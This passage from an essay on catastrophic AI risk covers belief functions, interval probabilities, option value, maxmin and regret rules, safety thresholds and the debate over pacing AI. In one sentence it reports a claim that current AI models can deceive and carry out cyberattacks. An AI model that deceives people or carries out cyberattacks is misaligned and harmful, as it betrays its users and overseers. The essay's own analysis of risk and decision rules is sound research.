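Pearl's evidence for this is a puzzle about three prisoners, each with a 1/3 probability of being the only guilty one. The jailer knows who is guilty and truthfully tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others. Nobody knows how the jailer would choose between them, so the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could now be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility that are both 1/2, so the gap between them disappears even though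 nobody has learned how the jailer chooses.

In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl reports Shafer's answer that Dempster's rule does not apply to this kind of puzzle, and asks for a precise test that would rule out the puzzle without ruling out practical uses. He also reports that all the commentators acknowledged problems with using these methods to guide decisions. One supporter, Strat, wrote in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (1990) that the theory has no formal procedure for making decisions and needs an extra assumption.

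### What Lohn claims for the method

Lohn acknowledges some of these problems, calling the variety of combination rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming". Lohn also admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, but they could be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy.

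The practical recommendation is only that policymakers still ask for a probability and then ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. This recommendation withstands most of the criticism, because policymakers can read the answers side by side without combining or converting them.

Lohn's suggestion that large Plausibility numbers may motivate more aggressive policy is harder to defend. A disaster that nobody has studied gets [0, 0, 1] and a Plausibility of 1, while one that researchers have partly ruled out gets a lower Plausibility. Governments that ranked threats by Plausibility would therefore prioritize spending on the threats they had studied least. A high Plausibility with a low Belief supports research more than it supports restrictions.

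### Interval probabilities as betting prices

An assessor can also express ignorance by giving a range of probabilities. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of 40%. The range means that inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as heads in a single flip.

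Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets such ranges as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens. An assessor with the range 25% to 50% would buy the ticket for up to $25, sell it for $50 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 40% would buy at any price below $40 and sell at any price above it. The gap between the assessor's buying and selling prices measures their ignorance. For human extinction the prices are hypothetical, because the bet could not be paid out if the event happened.

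The prices must not guarantee a loss. An assessor who would pay $60 for a ticket on a catastrophe and $50 for a ticket on no catastrophe could pay $110 for both and be sure to get back only $100. But the two buying prices can add up to less than $100, and they do whenever the assessor admits ignorance.

For a yes-or-no question, a range carries the same information as a triplet. For example, 25% to 50% corresponds to [0.25, 0.5, 0.25]. With more than two outcomes, ranges can express some states of knowledge that evidence theory cannot. Suppose exactly one of three companies will be first to build some system, and all you know is that none has more than a 50% chance. Pearl shows that evidence theory cannot represent this, because it would need a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs of companies. Those weights total 1.5, but they must sum to 1.

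A range represents a set of probability distributions that the assessor considers acceptable. The lower probability is the lowest that any of them gives, and the upper probability is the highest. When new evidence arrives, the assessor updates every distribution by Bayes' theorem and recalculates the range. In a model Walley proposed later, the set can contain every Beta prior with the weight of two observations, whatever its mean. With this set, after r failures in n tests, the probability that the next use fails ranges from r/(n + 2) to (r + 2)/(n + 2).

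| Evidence | Range for the next use |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| 20 tests, no failures | 0% to 9.1% |
| 1,000 tests, 100 failures | 10.0% to 10.2% |

The range starts at 0% to 100%, which represents complete ignorance, and narrows as evidence accumulates. But the assessor still has to limit how much weight the priors can have. If the set also included priors worth 1,000 observations, 20 clean tests would narrow the range only to between 0% and 98%. If the assessor set no limit, no number of tests would narrow the range.

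Evidence can also widen a range. In the prisoner puzzle, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty starts at exactly 1/3 and widens to a range of 0 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the jailer names. This range represents the uncertainty better than Dempster's 1/2, but it means that asking the jailer makes prisoner 1's estimate less precise whatever the answer.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that none of this is necessary, because a probability distribution already shows ignorance. Ana's Beta(1, 9) and Ben's Beta(100, 900) have the same mean and very different spreads. The die also has a Bayesian treatment. If you start by considering every possible share of stars equally likely, the three sides you have seen imply this distribution for the hidden ones:

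| Stars on the hidden sides | Chance of rolling a star | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 29% |
| 1 | 2/6 | 34% |
| 2 | 3/6 | 26% |
| 3 | 4/6 | 11% |

The extremes are the Belief of 1/6 and the Plausibility of 4/6, but the table also gives the probability of each case. The mean is 37%, a fair price for a bet on the next roll.

The difficulty is choosing a starting assumption. Someone who thought that each hidden side had an independent 50% chance of a star would get a mean of 42%, and nothing about the die favors either assumption. Treating all values as equally likely does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on how the question is posed. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a yearly risk, considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, and assumes that the risk is the same each year. The forecaster must then be 93% confident that the risk over a decade is above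 50%. Starting instead with equally likely values for the decade's risk would make the forecaster only 50% confident. Reporting a range avoids this inconsistency, because 0% to 100% per year becomes 0% to 100% per decade.

Lohn makes a similar complaint about distributions, which usually impose a shape that the analyst can't justify. But ranges have arbitrary endpoints too. An assessor who can't defend 40% may not be able to defend 25% and 50% either, and Pearl observes that people can seldom give precise limits for a probability interval. An assessor also needs a further rule to decide what to do when the price falls inside the range.

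In practice, the two sides can report similar results. A Bayesian who publishes results under several reasonable priors, as Ana could with means of 3.3% and 4.5%, is reporting a small set of distributions. If there are test results, a single distribution is usually better, because the evidence will outweigh most reasonable priors. If there are almost none, the range over several priors is more informative than any single distribution.

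### Scoring ignorance against outcomes

The Brier score is calculated from a single probability. An assessor could convert a triplet into one, but the score would depend on the conversion method. If no catastrophe occurs, [0.25, 0, 0.75] scores 1, the worst possible score, under Lohn's formula, 0.39 under an even split and 0.33 with a 50% prior.

Outcomes are even less useful for checking Belief. Rolling a star would not show that a Belief of 1/6 was wrong, because Belief describes what you had seen before the roll. An auditor would check it by asking which sides you had seen. So an auditor can check an expert's triplet only if the expert lists the evidence behind C and N. The value of I is harder to check for AI than for a die, because nobody knows how much evidence about AI is missing.

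Ranges can be proved wrong over many forecasts. If an assessor gives 25% to 50% for each of 100 independent events and only ten happen, the range was almost certainly too high, since even at 25% the chance of ten or fewer is below one in 1,000. But an assessor who always says "0% to 100%" can never be wrong, so a useful score must penalize wide ranges, and somebody has to choose how heavily. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

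Researchers could still test whether reported ignorance is informative. They could ask forecasters for a probability and a triplet on questions that will be answered within a year, then track how the forecasts change as news arrives. Forecasters who report more ignorance should revise their probabilities more in response to the same evidence, as Ana revised hers more than Ben did. If they don't, the third number in their triplets adds no information to the probability.

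## Deciding when the harm cannot be undone

Reporting ignorance alongside a probability is worth the extra work if it could change a decision. Suppose a regulator can let a company release an AI system now, or make it wait a year while researchers study the system. The system would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years and then become obsolete. Releasing it might also cause an irreversible catastrophe, with harm of 150 in the same units. The mean probability of catastrophe is 10%, whether people use the system for one year or two. For simplicity, the benefits count in full even if the catastrophe happens.

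Releasing the system now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5. After a year's wait, only one year of benefits remains, so releasing the system then at the same risk would be worth 10 − 15 = −5.

### When the spread changes the best choice

If the 10% is firm, a year of study will not change it. A regulator who waited would then block the system, so waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is better.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is zero and a 20% chance that it is 50%. The mean is still 10%. If a year's research will show which is true, the regulator can wait, then release the system for a gain of 10 if it is safe or block it if it is dangerous. The expected gain from waiting is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the regulator should wait.

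| What the regulator knows and can do | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is a firm 10% | 5 | 0 | Release |
| The risk is 0 or 50%, and research teaches nothing | 5 | 0 | Release |
| The risk is 0 or 50%, and research shows which | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| The same, but withdrawing the system after a year prevents all harm | 18 | 8 | Release |

If withdrawal prevents all harm, the regulator can collect the first year's 10 and then face the same choice, which is worth 8. The spread therefore changes the decision only when the regulator can learn something and can't undo a release. A person who maximizes expected utility needs only the mean for a single choice with nothing to learn, as the insurer of the 8,000 factories does.

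Economists have studied irreversible decisions about land and roads. Arrow and Fisher considered when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974). Henry used the example of a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974). He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse. In a restatement of this work, Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts made this mistake (*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, 1997).

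The option value of waiting is the gain from delaying an irreversible act until more is known. If R is the value of releasing the system next year, Fisher's formula becomes

E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0),

where E is again the mean. The first term lets the regulator choose after learning the risk, and the second makes the regulator choose beforehand. Here R is 10 if the system is safe and 10 − 75 = −65 if it is dangerous. The first term is 8 and the second is 0, since E[R] is −5. The formula can never give a negative result, because a regulator who learns something can always ignore it.

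Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the resulting rule, which is to act now only if the loss from waiting exceeds the expected value of the information. In this case the loss is 5 and the information is worth 8, so the regulator gains 3 by waiting. Fisher describes a second measure, from investment theory, which gives this net gain of 3, and calls it equivalent to the value of the information. The two are equal only when the regulator would have waited even without expecting to learn anything.

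The result holds for all-or-nothing choices like this one, but less generally when the regulator can choose how much to release. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another.

### How much the regulator needs to learn

Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Releasing the system next year is worthwhile if the risk is below 10/150, or 6.7%. If the risk were equally likely to be 8% or 12%, the regulator would block the system either way, so the research would be worthless.

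Suppose that Ana's and Ben's distributions described this catastrophe. Ben's 95% interval, from 8.2% to 11.9%, is entirely above 6.7%, so waiting is worth almost nothing to him. Ana's interval runs from 0.3% to 34%. Learning the exact risk would make waiting worth about 2.5 to her, which is still less than the 5 from releasing now. A wide distribution is a reason to consider waiting, but it isn't enough by itself to justify it.

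Research can also fail. If a year's work reveals the risk with probability q and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 8q, which beats immediate release only if q is above 62.5%. Suppose instead that the research produces a safety test that never raises a false alarm but misses a share m of dangerous systems. The regulator would release the systems the test misses, so waiting is worth 8 − 13m. The test has to catch at least 77% of dangerous systems to justify the delay.

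Some dangers may show up only in use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which a company learns by scaling the technology up. A limited trial is a compromise between the two. If a tenth of users get the system for a year, with a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the risk, and the trial reveals whether the system is safe, the trial is worth 1 − 1.5 + 8 = 7.5. That is nearly as much as waiting for research that works, and much more than waiting for research that doesn't. But if even a small release carries the full risk, perhaps because anyone could copy the system, the trial is worth 1 − 15 + 8 = −6.

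### Choosing by the worst case

The regulator may be unable to defend the 80% and 20%. The evidence might support only a range of 0 to 50% for the probability of catastrophe. Walley treated such interval probabilities as betting prices. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule for such cases. The regulator calculates the expected value of each act under every probability in the range, then picks the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

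Releasing now is worth between −55 and 20. Waiting for research that will reveal the risk is worth between 0 and 10, and never releasing is always worth 0. Maxmin ranks options by their lowest possible value, so it rules out releasing now but ranks waiting and never releasing equally, at 0.

Another rule uses regret, the difference between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded.

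| Act | Value if the risk is zero | Value if the risk is 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −55 | 55 |
| Wait and learn | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Waiting has the smallest possible regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same rule, choosing the option with the smallest possible regret, to decide how AI companies should divide their computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works.

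Under maxmin, the spread affects the decision even when there is nothing to learn. A regulator who maximizes expected utility would release the system for an expected gain of 5, while one who uses maxmin would refuse because the worst case is −55. The case for maxmin is that people reasonably treat a known 10% risk differently from an unknown risk that averages 10%, and many prefer to bet on known odds.

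The drawback of maxmin is that its verdict on immediate release depends only on the upper end of the range. It rejects immediate release whenever that end exceeds 20/150, or 13.3%, even if nearly all the evidence points to 1%. An opponent of the system therefore needs only to argue that 14% is possible. A softer rule weights the worst case by a and the best case by 1 − a. In this example, it favors release over never releasing if a is below 27%, but no evidence can show what a should be.

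### When the largest losses dominate

Using a single figure of 150 for the catastrophe also leaves out uncertainty about the size of the loss. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a loss of 1,500, a 0.1% chance of a loss of 15,000, and so on. Each adds 15 to the expected loss. Adding only the loss of 1,500 lowers the value of immediate release from 5 to −10, and adding them all makes the expected loss infinite. If each tenfold larger loss were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the expected loss would total about 16.7, and release would still be worth about 3.3.

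Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance itself produces dangerous, fat-tailed distributions. If a normal distribution's spread is known, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the center is about one in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from four observations, a standard Bayesian calculation raises that chance to about one in 270. Weitzman combined such a tail with the assumption that people's losses grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite unless the analyst caps losses, in which case it depends entirely on the cap.

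Critics mainly objected to the assumption that losses are unlimited. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. If it applied generally, people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2011) showed that if losses are limited, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on prevention as a fat-tailed one.

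The critics are right that an infinite expected loss gives no guidance, especially if several threats have one. Capping the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends on the cap. In the example with equal steps, a cap of 1,500 gives an expected loss of 30 and a cap of 15,000 gives 45. For AI, the cap is usually the value someone places on human survival. An analyst who uses a cap should publish it with the estimate, because it may influence the decision more than the probability does.

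### Safety limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Regulators in older industries often set a limit in advance instead of weighing each decision separately. In the best-known example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one event per 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming continuous flight.

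The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the limit to the average probability of each type of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk of one in ten million per hour. A calculated figure up to three times the limit can still pass. Meeting the limit is not enough on its own, since no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

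The FAA also doesn't demand a probability where nobody can calculate one. It considers errors by crews and maintenance staff infeasible to quantify. For evacuation equipment, it requires specific design features instead, because emergencies vary too much. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by requiring that no single failed safeguard can lead to catastrophe.

British nuclear regulation sets two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that this risk is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

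AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many judge only the increase in risk over a baseline, and that their baselines differ. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases that each add one percentage point of risk could all pass while the total rises by ten points.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk limits in principle, because a dangerous ability is only a proxy for harm. They also want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable before seeing the risk estimate. But AI risk estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to choose which abilities should trigger extra safeguards. A company could decide how much of an increase in the chance of a biological attack it will accept,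 estimate what level of laboratory skill would cause that increase, and test its models for that skill.

A more direct proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that each company might have to keep its existential risk below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. They consider this the best kind of rule if governments can carry it out well, but warn that it is open to incompetence or abuse because the assessments are subjective.

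Stating the limit per month makes 1% look smaller than it is. A company exactly at the limit would run an 11% risk over a year, and five such companies with independent risks would together run a 45% risk. No one could detect a violation from experience in time, because a company with a true risk of 3% a month would still have a 69% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89% for a company at the limit.

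### Whether to compare the mean or an upper bound

Suppose the regulator's limit is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A firm estimate of 10% is below the limit. If the risk is instead either zero or 50%, the mean is also below the limit, but the 95th percentile is 50%, which exceeds it.

If the limit is meant to control expected harm, the mean is the right figure to compare with it. An upper bound can rank risks in the wrong order. If a 12% limit applied to the upper bound, a system with a mean of 10% and an upper bound of 11% would pass, while one with a mean of 3% and an upper bound of 15% would fail.

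An upper bound can even be too lenient. If the chance that the system is dangerous were 4% instead of 20%, the 95th percentile would be zero but the mean would be 2%. A regulator who checked only this bound against a 1% limit would approve the system.

Bounds work better for frequent harms with plenty of data. Zhao and colleagues check one-sided bounds on harm against a declared ceiling before approving a change to an AI agent. More test runs tighten the bound, so the company has a reason to do more and can't pass through luck in a small sample.

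For a rare catastrophe, a regulator could compare the risk limit with a mean estimate that includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong. The spread of the estimate would then help the regulator decide whether to ask for more evidence before an irreversible step. Limits that allow only "yes" or "no" leave out this option. Koessler and colleagues describe limits with a middle zone, in which a company may have to gather specific information before it goes ahead.

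### When delay also does harm

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a "lack of full scientific certainty" about serious and irreversible damage does not justify delaying protection. They connect the principle to managing a risk while information is still arriving, as AI regulators must also do.

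Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects that such a rule forbids every option, because inaction has dangers too. For example, patients may die whether a regulator approves a new medicine or blocks it. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

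Delaying AI could do irreversible harm if people die of diseases it would have helped cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The constructed case already subtracts a year of lost benefits from the value of waiting. If deaths during the delay subtract another 4 in the same units, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 4 and immediate release is better.

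The objection defeats a rule that covers only one side. It also weakens maxmin, which could not choose between waiting and releasing if their worst outcomes were equally bad. The objection doesn't defeat the calculation of option value, which includes irreversible losses on both sides. Sunstein himself accepts narrower forms of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms, provided that regulators also weigh the downsides of the precautions.

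### When rivals may not wait

Now suppose two countries face the same choice, and their systems share a hidden danger. Releasing either system could cause the catastrophe, which would lower each country's payoff by 150. The table shows one country's payoff.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 8 | −7 |
| Country releases now | 5 | 5 |

If the rival releases, a country that waits still bears the expected loss of 15 and gives up a year of benefits. It should wait only if it thinks the rival has less than a 20% chance of releasing. Neither country has a reason to break an agreement to wait if it trusts the other to keep it. But if releasing alone brought 15 a year instead of 10, a country would get 15 by breaking the agreement and 8 by keeping it, so trust would no longer be enough to sustain the agreement.

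*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a similar race between two states and assumes that more time for safety research makes a safe system more likely. Because this is an assumption, the model can't show how much researchers would learn from a real delay.

The payoffs depend on what the rival can do alone. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with employee-like access, so that others can verify promises to slow down. In terms of the table, verification would help a country judge whether its rival's chance of releasing is below 20%.

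### What the arguments for slowing AI assume about learning

Many of the 2026 arguments for "pacing" AI, or slowing the growth of its capabilities, depend on how much people could learn in the time gained. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. In his view, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The constructed case supports the same change of mind, because waiting becomes the better choice once q rises above 62.5%.

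Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason to wait, which applies even when the risk is known. He argues that developers can change the chance of disaster, so AI is not like a roll of dice with fixed odds. If the risk is known to be 10% but a year of safety work would cut it to 2%, waiting is worth 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 5 for releasing now. A regulator would want to know whether a company is waiting to learn about the risk, which calls for better tests, or to reduce it, which calls for better safeguards.

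He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Whether pessimism about research weakens the case for waiting depends on the size of the loss. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,500 instead of 150, releasing now would be worth −130, and waiting would be the best choice even if the research had little chance of success.

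*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The model's inputs are mostly judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. In the model, a regulator promises to keep monthly risk below roughly 1% and to delay each new level of capability by no more than 12 months.

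Without new safety knowledge, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the research productivity in Gan's central case, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator can't keep both promises if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. The actual threshold is higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop the models.

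One plan that can work is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the original development path. In this model, computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and all of it over the first two years.

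These figures are only as good as the judgments behind them, but the model shows what a guarantee requires. Gan requires the limits on both risk and delay to hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, which is worst-case reasoning like maxmin. Nobody has measured that productivity, and a regulator who can't rule out a value near zero can guarantee a limit on risk or a limit on delay, but not both. Waiting also carries risk in Gan's model, because existing AI models continue to pose a risk every month that people use them.

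*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises similar doubts about stopping only when a company can't show that its next model is safe. A driver heading for a cliff should brake early even if the distance is known exactly, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone currently knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable of serious harm. Without one, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under pressure to approve.

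Koh and Sanguanmoo favor limiting how far a company can scale up its technology in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning privately or how much it stands to gain. The regulator still uses ordinary probabilities for the danger itself and plans for the worst case only about the company's private information and potential gains. A company can go slower than the limit if its private evidence is worrying, and the limit still binds if the company ignores that evidence.
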